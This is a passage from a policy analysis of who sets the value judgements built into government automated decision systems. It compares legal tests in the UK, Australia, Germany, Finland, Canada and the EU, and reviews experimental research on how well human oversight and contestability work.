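Nyrup and colleagues doubted that new ethical principles would help public servants, because the hard part is usually choosing between principles when a system promotes one and threatens another. They proposed a more concrete guideline, "Do not automate value judgements", though their full wording is less strict. It says that AI systems should not make, or substantially contribute to, decisions that rely on potentially controversial value judgements "without human oversight". It also says that people should make every relevant value judgement explicit, and that the responsible officials should validate each one as far as possible.

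The guideline therefore covers decision support as well as full automation. It would also permit a system to apply a contested value, provided officials had examined and approved that value and continued to oversee the system.

The argument for reserving value judgements for people starts from the claim that nobody can apply an ethical theory like a formula. Someone who knows the context has to judge, and reasonable people will judge differently. Nyrup and colleagues therefore leave contested judgements to voting, public consultation and the courts. Public officials either belong to these institutions or carry out their decisions, so they have a duty to ensure that public services reflect values the institutions have approved.

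An unconstrained system bypasses all of this. In the policing example, no council votes to neglect fraud, and engineers can't recover the missing judgement by inspecting the model. Nyrup and colleagues point out that most machine-learning systems contain only correlations and no information about which values their decisions affect.

This is a strong argument against settling contested questions silently, but a weaker one against automation, because a judgement that parliament has made openly remains legitimate when software applies it. Nyrup and colleagues seem to accept this, writing that officials can remain accountable for automated decisions if other people can check that the values came from a proper democratic process. They object mainly to systems applying value judgements that nobody with the authority to do so has made.

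### What the Committee adopted

In its February 2020 report, the Committee on Standards in Public Life wanted public officials to control AI, "retain some involvement in all automated decision-making processes", and answer for the results. This is broader than the Cambridge guideline because it covers routine decisions, such as renewing a parking permit, as well as disputed questions of fairness, but it doesn't single out value judgements. The Committee also accepted that monitoring and evaluation might be enough involvement for simple decisions.

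The Committee quoted a sentence from the Cambridge submission about how hard it is for public servants to be open when they cannot explain how a system reached a decision. Nyrup and colleagues had distinguished explanations of why a prediction is reliable, for example why litter on a street is associated with crime, from explanations of which value judgements make the resulting decision acceptable. The Committee concentrated on how a system reaches its results and which variables it uses, and concluded that public bodies could usually get such explanations by choosing simpler models and asking suppliers for explanations early.

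The two texts differ most on objectivity, the principle that officials should decide impartially and on merit. The Cambridge researchers had argued that deciding whether a bias is acceptable in exchange for some other good quality is itself a value judgement. In its chapter on objectivity, the Committee treated the threat as data bias, meaning unrepresentative samples and records of past prejudice, and discussed remedies such as diverse teams and larger datasets.

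Some of the Committee's witnesses did raise questions of value. Sana Khareghani, who headed the government's Office for AI, doubted that cleaning the data was enough, and asked whose rules the cleaners would follow and who had decided those rules were right. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation warned that a reoffending model blind to sex would probably lead to disproportionately harsh sentences for women, who reoffend less often than men. Someone must decide whether equal treatment means ignoring sex or taking it into account. The Committee thought more research into technical solutions was necessary, but such research cannot settle that question.

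None of the Committee's 15 recommendations mentions value judgements. The closest is that service providers should take account of diverse "points of view" to tackle bias and discrimination. The omission probably follows from the Committee's general position that AI required no fundamental change to public sector practice and that organisations could handle it through traditional risk management. Risk management works well when people agree on what counts as harm, but the benefits agency has to decide how bad a false flag is before it can say which of its two thresholds carries the greater risk.

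DCMS, the ministry then responsible for digital policy, replied for the government in May 2021 in its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report*. It answered the eight recommendations addressed to government and did not discuss value judgements. When the Committee asked for mandatory, published impact assessments, for instance, DCMS pointed to a set of questions in its updated ethics framework, with a scoring system to show when a project needed more work. The Committee had not recommended the Cambridge guideline, so the government did not have to accept or reject it.

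### Australia's test of discretion

By then, Australian officials had been working with a related rule for more than 15 years. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the federal government on administrative law, published 27 principles for automated assistance. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the council thought systems that make decisions, rather than help a person make them, were generally suitable only for decisions with non-discretionary elements. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, updated this guide with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department.

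The guide lists signs that a law gives discretion to an official. These include a range of options, the word "may", a requirement that the official be satisfied of something, and a standard that takes broad judgement to apply, such as "fit and proper person". Facts alone don't determine these decisions, because the official decides how much weight each fact deserves.

The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) gives an example of a decision that passes the test. If an agency must approve a payment to any applicant over 18, software can read the applicant's age from identity documents and approve the payment. Whether an applicant is a fit and proper person to hold a licence fails the test. The main objection to automating that decision is legal, because an official with discretion must consider each case on its merits. A program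 that rigidly applies preset criteria would "fetter" that discretion, which is the legal term for restricting it in advance.

The current advice is more cautious than prohibitive. The Ombudsman tells agencies to avoid automating discretions until they get independent legal advice, because the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, similarly asks agencies in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) to consult the Attorney-General's Department before requesting a power to automate judgements. It also warns them that Senate committees will look for such powers.

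OPC adds that the law must name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. This gives a claimant someone to hold to account, but it doesn't require anyone to have exercised judgement, so a department head could be legally responsible for many decisions without having read any of them.

Parliament can also change which judgements are left to people. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that it would allow the minister to automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human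 judgement and make the results harder for people to review.

In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, introduced a bill with the opposite aim. It would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to the summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking website OPAX.

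### Germany and Finland

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has a margin of assessment where the courts largely accept its own evaluation, as they do with the marking of state examinations. Online car registration can be fully automated because road traffic law permits this and fixes the requirements. A building authority may choose whether to order the demolition of an illegally built garage, so it cannot fully automate that decision.

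The German test leaves out many value judgements. German courts fully review how authorities apply most vague legal terms, so applying such a term usually involves no margin of assessment in the technical sense. For example, trade law obliges the authority to ban an "unreliable" trader where this is necessary to protect the public. Deciding that someone is unreliable requires a value judgement, but the courts treat it as a question with one correct answer. A legislature could therefore permit software to make that decision under the wording of section 35a. The section also covers only full automation, so it does not apply when software recommends a refusal and an official signs it.

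The Finnish Government's *Algorithm as a decision-maker?* (2019) mapped the legal framework and risks of algorithmic decisions by public authorities. Finland's general rules on automated decisions took effect in May 2023. Under these rules, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed beforehand that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people have written based on the law, which excludes models that derive their own rules from past cases.

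A fixed-rate student grant would pass the Finnish test if public registers showed that the applicant was enrolled and earned less than the limit. An official would have to judge whether a repayment should be waived because collecting it would be unreasonable in the claimant's circumstances. Software could then calculate the remaining debt and issue the decision.

The three tests give different results for another example from the Attorney-General's Department. Under the law in this example, an agency must make a payment if it is for a charitable purpose, and a machine-learning system infers from earlier decisions whether a new purpose qualifies. The agency has no choice about the outcome, but people disagree about what is charitable, and the system would apply former officials' views to new applicants. Finland's rules would exclude the system because nobody wrote the rule it follows. In Germany,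 the result would depend on whether the courts recognised a margin of assessment. Australian drafters would class the question as an evaluation against given criteria and tell the agency to seek advice.

Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds that the regulatory frameworks of the European Union, the United States and Spain, by contrast, do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions. He instead proposes conditions on its use, including a duty of care, a duty to give reasons, and review by the courts.

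### The German code for automated driving

In a car crash there is no official whose discretion the law could protect, so the ethics commission on automated driving appointed by Germany's transport minister had to consider the program itself. It published 20 rules in 2017. The commission held that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise them or program an answer that is beyond ethical question. In unavoidable accidents, it also prohibited any distinction based on personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

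Under these rules, a car may hit a parked van to avoid a pedestrian, but it may not steer towards an 80-year-old to spare a child. In 2021, the German parliament amended road traffic law to ban weighing lives by personal characteristics.

The commissioners also refused to let programmers offset victims against one another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. These positions are consistent if the program is chosen before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose a car must hit either a group of three people or one person alone, and each of the four is equally likely to be in any of the four positions. Programming the car to hit the group gives each person a 3/4 chance of injury, while programming it to hit the person alone gives each a 1/4 chance, so all four have reason to prefer the second program in advance. The argument fails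 if their chances are unequal. For example, if cyclists usually ride alone and other people usually travel in groups, the second program shifts danger onto cyclists.

The ban on personal features directly limits which values engineers may build into the software. The rule on dilemmas gives them much less guidance. A car facing a dilemma will brake, swerve or carry on, whether or not its makers decided what it should do, and each of these favours somebody. Ordinary driving involves the same kind of choice far more often. For example, a car that keeps further from lorries may have to pass closer to cyclists.

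### Thresholds and rules that the tests leave alone

The Australian, German and Finnish tests protect a person's judgement in the individual case, but they miss the effect of software not flagging a case. Suppose the benefits agency's software only flags claims, and investigators decide everything afterwards. OPC lists the decision whether to start an investigation among its examples of judgement. With the high threshold, investigators can use all the judgement the law allows on the flagged claims, but in practice the software has decided not to investigate the other 9,550.

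If the agency switches to the low threshold, investigators keep the same discretion over each claim they receive. A lawyer checking the system for fettered discretion could approve both versions without noticing that the agency had changed its view of how much a false flag matters.

The legal meaning of "decision" makes the threshold easier to miss. The Attorney-General's Department explains that Australian courts generally reserve the word for an outcome that is final or operative and determinative, and exclude conclusions reached along the way. A risk score is usually one of those earlier conclusions. The department recognises that some automated steps affect the final decision so strongly that the same safeguards may be appropriate. It also notes that human choices in design and training shape the results of machine learning, which is close to acknowledging built-in values. However, its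 paper is a public consultation paper and imposes no obligations on agencies.

Australia's aged care system shows how protecting human discretion can help without changing the values built into a tool. Since November 2025, assessors have had to use a tool that classifies older people for funding based on data the assessors collect. iTnews reports that many people who asked for reassessment after their health declined were placed at lower levels of support, and that assessors could not override the result. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review, which shows widespread dissatisfaction but not how many classifications were wrong.

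Senators from several parties then passed a bill through the upper house requiring such tools to "support, not replace" an assessor's professional judgement. If it becomes law, an assessor could correct a result that plainly doesn't fit the person being assessed. But the tool would still compare different kinds of need in the same way, and that comparison would determine the funding of everyone whose assessor did not intervene.

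### Values fixed by a legislature

Defenders of these rules can reply that a fixed rule may contain a value judgement without harming democracy. An age limit of 18 denies the payment to someone who turns 18 tomorrow, however mature or needy that person is. Reasonable people might prefer a limit of 16, or an interview. But parliament chose 18 in public, anyone can read the rule, and voters can elect people who will change it. Software that checks a date of birth adds no further value judgement. Nyrup and colleagues would have little reason to object, since they rely on voting, among other institutions, to settle such disagreements.

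The reply is persuasive when the legislature has considered the value in question. Often it has only considered whether to let a computer make the decision. Since 2001, Australian social security law has let the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department has counted 46 federal acts that authorise automation of some kind. A law that permits a program doesn't set how many honest claimants the program may flag to catch one more irregular claim. Even a precise statute has to be translated into code, and the Attorney-General's Department warns that the resulting algorithm can misrepresent or oversimplify the law, or reflect a misunderstanding of it.

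Germany's requirement for a legal provision has a similar limit, because lawmakers must approve automation but need not approve the values built into the system. Finland's requirement that people write the processing rules is closer to the Cambridge proposal, because somebody has to put each rule into words and a colleague or a court can ask for the reasons behind it. The person who writes the rule may still be an official with no mandate to settle a contested question.

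### The flaws of human discretion

Reserving judgement for people also assumes that they exercise it reasonably well, and there is considerable evidence against this. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* describes well-documented errors and biases in how people think and how groups decide. Bell's *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021) argues that the discretion of low-level officials leads to inconsistent decisions and departures from policy, an endemic problem that AI could in theory address. It also warns that opaque systems and their unintuitive correlations threaten core values of administrative law.

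Witnesses told the Committee on Standards in Public Life about a study in which judges made harsher decisions just before lunch. (Critics of the study argued that the cases were not heard in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to appear at the end of a session.) Some witnesses could imagine the duty of objectivity one day requiring public bodies to use AI for certain decisions.

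Suppose a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being irregular. Under the error-cost formula, an official who thinks one miss is as bad as nine false flags will investigate anything above 10 per cent, so she opens an inquiry. A colleague who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad investigates only above 50 per cent, so she leaves the claim alone. The claimant's treatment depends on which official handles the file, and neither may ever have stated how she weighs the two mistakes. A common threshold would remove this inconsistency.

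Consistency also carries a risk, because a mistaken rule then affects everyone. In evidence to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay said that AI can replicate human error, often at large scale. Deakin Law School added that violations that might otherwise affect a small group can become systemic. Software is also not always much more accurate than the people it assists. In Durham, the model's accuracy and the custody officers' differed by less than two percentage points.

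This evidence gives an agency good reason to limit how far its officials may follow their own ratios, but it does not help the agency choose the common ratio.

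## Can human oversight correct the values in a system?

Where the law does not reserve a decision for an official, most governments let software recommend or decide, and rely on human oversight to control it. Human oversight means that a person reviews, approves, overrides or monitors automated decisions. Governments expect overseers to catch errors and also to protect fairness, dignity and fundamental rights, which involves value judgements.

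### Approving, intervening and monitoring

In the closest form of oversight, a person approves every decision. At the benefits agency, no payment would stop until an investigator had read the file and agreed. Engineers call this "human in the loop". In a looser form, "human over the loop", the software acts by itself, but someone watches and can step in. The agency's system might suspend payments automatically, and a supervisor could reverse a suspension that looked wrong. In the loosest form, staff leave individual cases to the software and monitor the results, perhaps by checking each month how many suspended claims turned out to be valid.

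Guidance generally treats human approval of each case as the strongest protection. It probably is for an individual claimant, but it is a poor way to detect the values built into a system. An investigator who reads one file at a time can't see what share of honest claimants the software flags, but a colleague with the monthly figures can, even if she never speaks to a claimant.

### How guidance chooses a form

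Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary template for companies, includes a two-by-two grid for deciding how closely people should be involved in a decision. A company rates both the probability and the severity of harm from the decision as high or low. The grid does not assign a form of oversight to each of its four cells, and companies should also consider whether the harm can be reversed. In the framework's example, an online shop can let software choose which food products to recommend to customers because a poor recommendation does little harm.

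Rating the severity of a harm is itself a value judgement. The two benefits officials who disagreed about the harm of a false flag would rate its severity differently, so one might let the software run alone while the other might want a person to approve each case.

In Canada, before departments use a project, they must score it with a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels, from little impact at level 1 to very high impact at level 4. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level reflects factors such as people's economic interests and how long the effects last. A department cannot lower a project's level by adding the safeguards that the level requires.

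An agency also cannot easily avoid Canada's rules by having an official sign each decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that merely assist an officer, which Germany's section 35a does not. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after the directive's fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists changes that include more transparency, better testing and monitoring, and stronger accountability for senior officials.

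In its 2020 report, the Committee on Standards in Public Life treated oversight as a spectrum, with a person making each decision at one end and people only monitoring and evaluating the system at the other. It left public bodies to choose a suitable point for each use. It also recommended that they document who is responsible for a system and ensure that its operators can exercise that responsibility "in a meaningful way".

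The European Union's AI Act will give member states a common rule. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. Lawmakers originally set the high-risk rules to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and public benefits.

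Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Better Together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the Act, suggests that the anomalies overseers must respond to may include unfair outputs. But in all four texts, how closely a decision is overseen depends mainly on how much harm it could do, and hardly at all on whether people disagree about the values behind it.

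In polling reported by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, 69 per cent of people said they would be more comfortable with public bodies using AI if a human made the final judgement. That gives governments a good reason to offer human involvement, since people who distrust a benefits system may not claim what they are owed. But the poll measured only comfort, and respondents may have imagined a reviewer with more power than most reviewers have.

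### One claim under review

Suppose the benefits agency has decided that missing one irregular claim is as bad as nine false flags, which sets the threshold at 10 per cent. The software gives a part-time cleaner's claim a score of 14 per cent, because her declared income differs from her employer's figure. An investigator opens the file and sees the score, the two figures and a button that suspends payment. She calls the employer, who explains that he paid two months' wages at once. When she enters the correct figure, the score falls to 3 per cent and she closes the case.

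Here oversight works exactly as its supporters hope. The investigator found a fact that the model lacked, and an honest claimant kept her money.

The next claim also scores 14 per cent, but every fact in the file is correct. The claimant simply resembles people whose claims investigators have found faulty. If the score is reliable, there is an 86 per cent chance that he has done nothing wrong. The investigator thinks a false flag is as bad as a miss, so by her own standard she should leave alone any claim that scores below 50 per cent. But she cannot see from her screen that someone at the agency chose to treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false flag, so she may reasonably assume that the software flagged the man because something is wrong with his claim.

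The reviewer applies the agency's ratio without knowing it if she investigates the claimant, or her own ratio, also without stating it, if she closes the file. Her decision doesn't change the 10 per cent threshold for the next claimant, and she will never see claims that score just below it, at 9 per cent.

An agency could show the investigator the ratio beside each score, or let her report that the threshold seems too low. She would then understand the value judgement she was carrying out, but she still couldn't change it. Letting each investigator decide how much weight to give each kind of error would only make decisions inconsistent again.

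### Reviewers who defer

Most of the research on oversight asks whether reviewers catch mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, compared that research with what governments expect. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by their central demand. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The collection is not a balanced sample of national guidance, because 23 of the documents are laws or bills and ten concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. It does include Canada's directive and official reports from New Zealand.

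An agency can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Rules that emphasise discretion assume that the reviewer will use it well. The documents that call for meaningful input don't define it precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information.

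Green argues that none of these conditions is a reliable safeguard. Judges and caseworkers can usually disagree with a score already. In several experiments, explanations of how a system reached its result did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Researchers have also found that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the system, so people may still fail to consider everything relevant.

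Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the matter less closely. It can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). At the benefits agency, an investigator who suspends an honest claimant because of a score makes an error of commission, and staff who never look at an unflagged claim may make an error of omission.

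In Green's example from London, police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, even though they didn't have to follow the system. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong match. The companies behind the technology and the city's police chief blamed the investigation, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The people who chose to use such a system in a city with a large Black population had made a far more important decision than the detective did.

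In some of the experiments in Green's review, judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions on bail or sentencing, and seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge deciding on bail may also want to consider whether the defendant will lose a job or has children to look after. A score for one consideration can therefore change the value judgment a person makes, even if the score is accurate and the person is free to ignore it. Judges may behave differently with a real defendant in front of them.

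A 2025 hiring experiment found that people deferred strongly to an AI system's preferences. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races for 16 occupations. Participants who worked alone, or with a simulated AI system that had no racial preference, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. The researchers matched the quality of the CVs, so participants often had no strong reason to reject the recommendation. That probably increased the effect, but it also makes the experiment relevant to claims near a threshold, where the facts do not settle the decision either.

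Experience may not solve the problem. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The article, like Green, acknowledges that oversight sometimes works. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors.

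If investigators at the benefits agency follow every recommendation the system makes, the agency's nine-to-one ratio will apply to everyone, and the investigators' signatures will not show whether anyone with the proper authority chose that ratio.

### Reviewers who override

Reviewers who resist a system's advice do not necessarily improve its decisions. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increases the number in detention. He treats these overrides as harmful, but some may reflect a different view of which errors are worse, since a judge who fears a serious crime more than an unnecessary month in jail will detain more people. Green also cites a finding that judges often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score, which is much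 harder to defend.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to advice and whether they accept it selectively. In the first, 605 participants assessed teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

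The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Whether the advice came from software or a person again made no significant difference, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence. A reviewer who does this appears to exercise independent judgement because she accepts some recommendations and rejects others, but prejudice influences which ones she accepts.

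In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, public events can change reviewers' values, which is encouraging, but it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

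The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in 2023 to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Each participant made 12 choices. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had added numbers in an earlier task, or how much money the applicant had returned in a lending game.

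Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher overall than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

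Even so, the advice affected whom they chose. Participants who worked alone tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair system showed no such tendency, and those advised by the generic one discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality. Participants had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences influenced their choices just as much with either system as without one. The professionals therefore took on some of the system's values while still applying their own.

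In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override a system. Public officials might well see their role the same way, often rightly, because they should normally carry out policies that the proper authority has adopted. But a reviewer with that attitude is unlikely to question a threshold that her own agency has set.

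The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first conclusion is well supported for the tasks tested, but the stakes were only a few euros, and no participant was deciding a public benefit under rules that a court could enforce. The example of the Dutch civil servants suggests that officials may act differently from other people.

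Reviewers who defer to an automated system leave its values in place, while those who override it may replace them with values that nobody has approved. An agency that tries to reduce deference by encouraging its staff to disagree with the system more often could therefore increase the influence of unapproved values.

### What would count as a correct review?

Researchers usually detect automation bias by giving people deliberately wrong advice and counting how many follow it. This works when the question has a right answer, such as whether two photographs show the same man. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers under Article 14 must also protect fundamental rights, where the right answer may be unclear. Its example is hiring software, which the provider may have designed around one understanding of fairness. The paper asks whether an overseer at the company using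 the software would be bound by that understanding.

Suppose the provider thinks fairness means that equally qualified men and women should have the same chance of an interview, while the overseer thinks the firm should interview equal numbers of each. She overrides the system to add two women to the interview list, which corrects an error by her standard but introduces one by the provider's. If she had accepted the original list, anyone judging whether she had deferred too readily to the system would first have to choose between the two standards.

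The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores in sentencing provided they kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to consult it, and if it may, the court has to decide whether the score is good enough for that use. A defender of the court could answer that a score might reasonably confirm a judge's view or prompt a second look, but the judge would still need to know which mistake the score's designers treated as worse.

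### Overseeing the design

One reply to this evidence is that people should oversee a system's values before it handles its first case. Gaudeul and colleagues distinguish "individual" oversight, in which people can override particular recommendations, from "systemic" oversight, in which they make sure the system is fair beforehand. In their own fair system, leaving out gender and nationality reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent. The designers had to decide beforehand whether that loss was worth accepting, and a loan officer comparing two applicants could not have reopened the question.

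The Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended that service providers assess the risks to public standards while designing a system, and again whenever they substantially change the design. Canadian departments must have outside experts review projects at impact levels 2, 3 and 4, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. These reviewers can consider the whole system, unlike an investigator with a single file.

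Human overseers can judge the harm from errors only if someone has written it down, and they may miss later changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule, and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. If the benefits agency switched from its high threshold to its low one, it would investigate 800 more honest people. But an official might see no need for an update, because the software would still perform the same function on the same claims.

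### Reviewing the institution

Green wants to replace faith in individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while software could do most of the work when the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In mixed cases, people would remain in charge unless careful research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

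The agency would also have to test its reviewers, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. Finally, it would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this last step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

This proposal places responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it would probably have exposed Detroit's error rate before anyone was arrested. Requiring tests of reviewers is also sensible, but the results can be hard to interpret without agreement on how serious each kind of error is, as the benefits agency's case shows.

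Suppose the agency uses its low threshold, and reviewers read each flagged file before an investigation starts. In a trial, they release 60 per cent of the regular claims and 20 per cent of the irregular ones.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Regular claims investigated | 1,000 | 400 |
| Irregular claims missed | 100 | 180 |
| Total mistakes | 1,100 | 580 |
| Total harm, if one miss equals nine false flags | 1,900 | 2,020 |

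The reviewers nearly halve the number of mistakes, raising accuracy from 89 to 94.2 per cent, but by the agency's own ratio they do more harm than good. They spare 600 honest claimants an investigation and let 80 more irregular claims through, which is an improvement only if one miss is less bad than 7.5 false flags (600/80). Based on the same trial, an agency that considers a miss as bad as nine false flags would reject the review, while one that considers it as bad as five would adopt it.

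Green recognises that the meaning of "improves" depends on a decision's context and goals, and mentions accuracy and fairness as common standards. His procedure could account for how harmful different errors are if the agency had to state this in its written case. Otherwise, a council might approve a system because its reviewers had made it more accurate, and never learn which mistakes they had reduced and which they had increased.

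### Training in moral reflection

Other researchers hope to make overseers better at moral judgement. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) argue that organisations tend to treat oversight as one more procedure, although its purpose is to bring in human judgement. They devised "moral exercises", partly inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants study a realistic AI system alone and write down a risk or a recommendation. They then sit in a circle and take turns reading their notes aloud while the others copy them down, without discussion. Each person chooses someone else's recommendation, and in the full version small groups then agree on a shortlist.

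Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots between June and December 2024. Thirteen employees of a digital services company in Milan spent half a day considering an AI assistant that the company was developing to search its internal documents. Two groups in Germany, 20 people at an AI ethics workshop and 15 university students, each had 90 minutes to consider an AI tutor. The employees rated the exercise 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection, and all gave the highest rating to the statement that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. Workshop participants often relied on stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which the researchers took as a sign of less personal engagement.

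These were small groups without a comparison group, and nobody tested whether the participants became better at overseeing a system. Some participants asked what guaranteed that their recommendations were morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo answer that the exercises are meant to improve how people deliberate, and that moral decisions can seldom be classed as correct or incorrect. This is fair, but it means two well-trained investigators could still disagree about how bad a false flag is.

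Group discussion can also change which values prevail. One student said they would have put sustainability first when working alone, but the group concentrated on shared concerns such as privacy. A workshop participant worried that the final selection would overlook marginal voices. The 90-minute sessions had left out the stage in which groups were meant to revisit isolated opinions, so the full exercise may do better.

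The Milan pilot had the most practical effect. Some participants were building the assistant, and the company used a report of the participants' recommendations when it developed the assistant further. This suggests that a benefits agency could hold such an exercise with the staff who set the threshold as well as the investigators who will work under it, while the staff can still change it.

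## Can people contest the values or only the outcome?

Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge an automated decision and have it changed. Reviewers inside an agency seldom question the values in its software, because they can't see them or because they feel bound by them. Affected people have more reason to object, but most guidance is much clearer about their right to challenge the result than the value judgement behind it.

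### Five things a person might challenge

Suppose the benefits agency suspends payments while it investigates a flagged claim, and its software flags a man whose claim scores 14 per cent. He could challenge:

- **the facts**, if the agency has recorded his wages wrongly;
- **how the agency applied the rule**, if it counted a tax refund as wages;
- **the model's accuracy**, if claims like his turn out to be irregular much less often than the scores predict;
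- **the threshold or weighting**, if he thinks it wrong to suspend payments to people who are 86 per cent likely to be honest;
- **the purpose**, if he thinks the agency should look for underpayments as hard as it looks for overpayments.

A reviewer can settle a dispute about a claimant's wages or tax refund by reading his file, but she would need results for many claimants to test the model's accuracy. The claimant's objection to the threshold could be sound even if every fact was right and the model worked perfectly. If that objection succeeded, the agency would owe the same correction to everyone it had flagged with a similar score.

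### What the guidance offers

Contestability is one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles. Officials first proposed that anyone affected by an algorithm should be able to challenge its "use or output". In the final version of November 2019, the Australian Government limited the right to challenge to cases of significant impact, but extended it to impacts on communities, groups and the environment. The meaning of "significant" depends on the context.

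The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* says federal agencies should notify people when AI has "materially influenced" an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and explain how to challenge it. This includes cases where software only made a recommendation. People should keep the review rights they would have had if an official had decided alone. In Australia these usually include merits review, in which a tribunal can make a fresh decision, and judicial review, in which a court considers only whether the decision was lawful.

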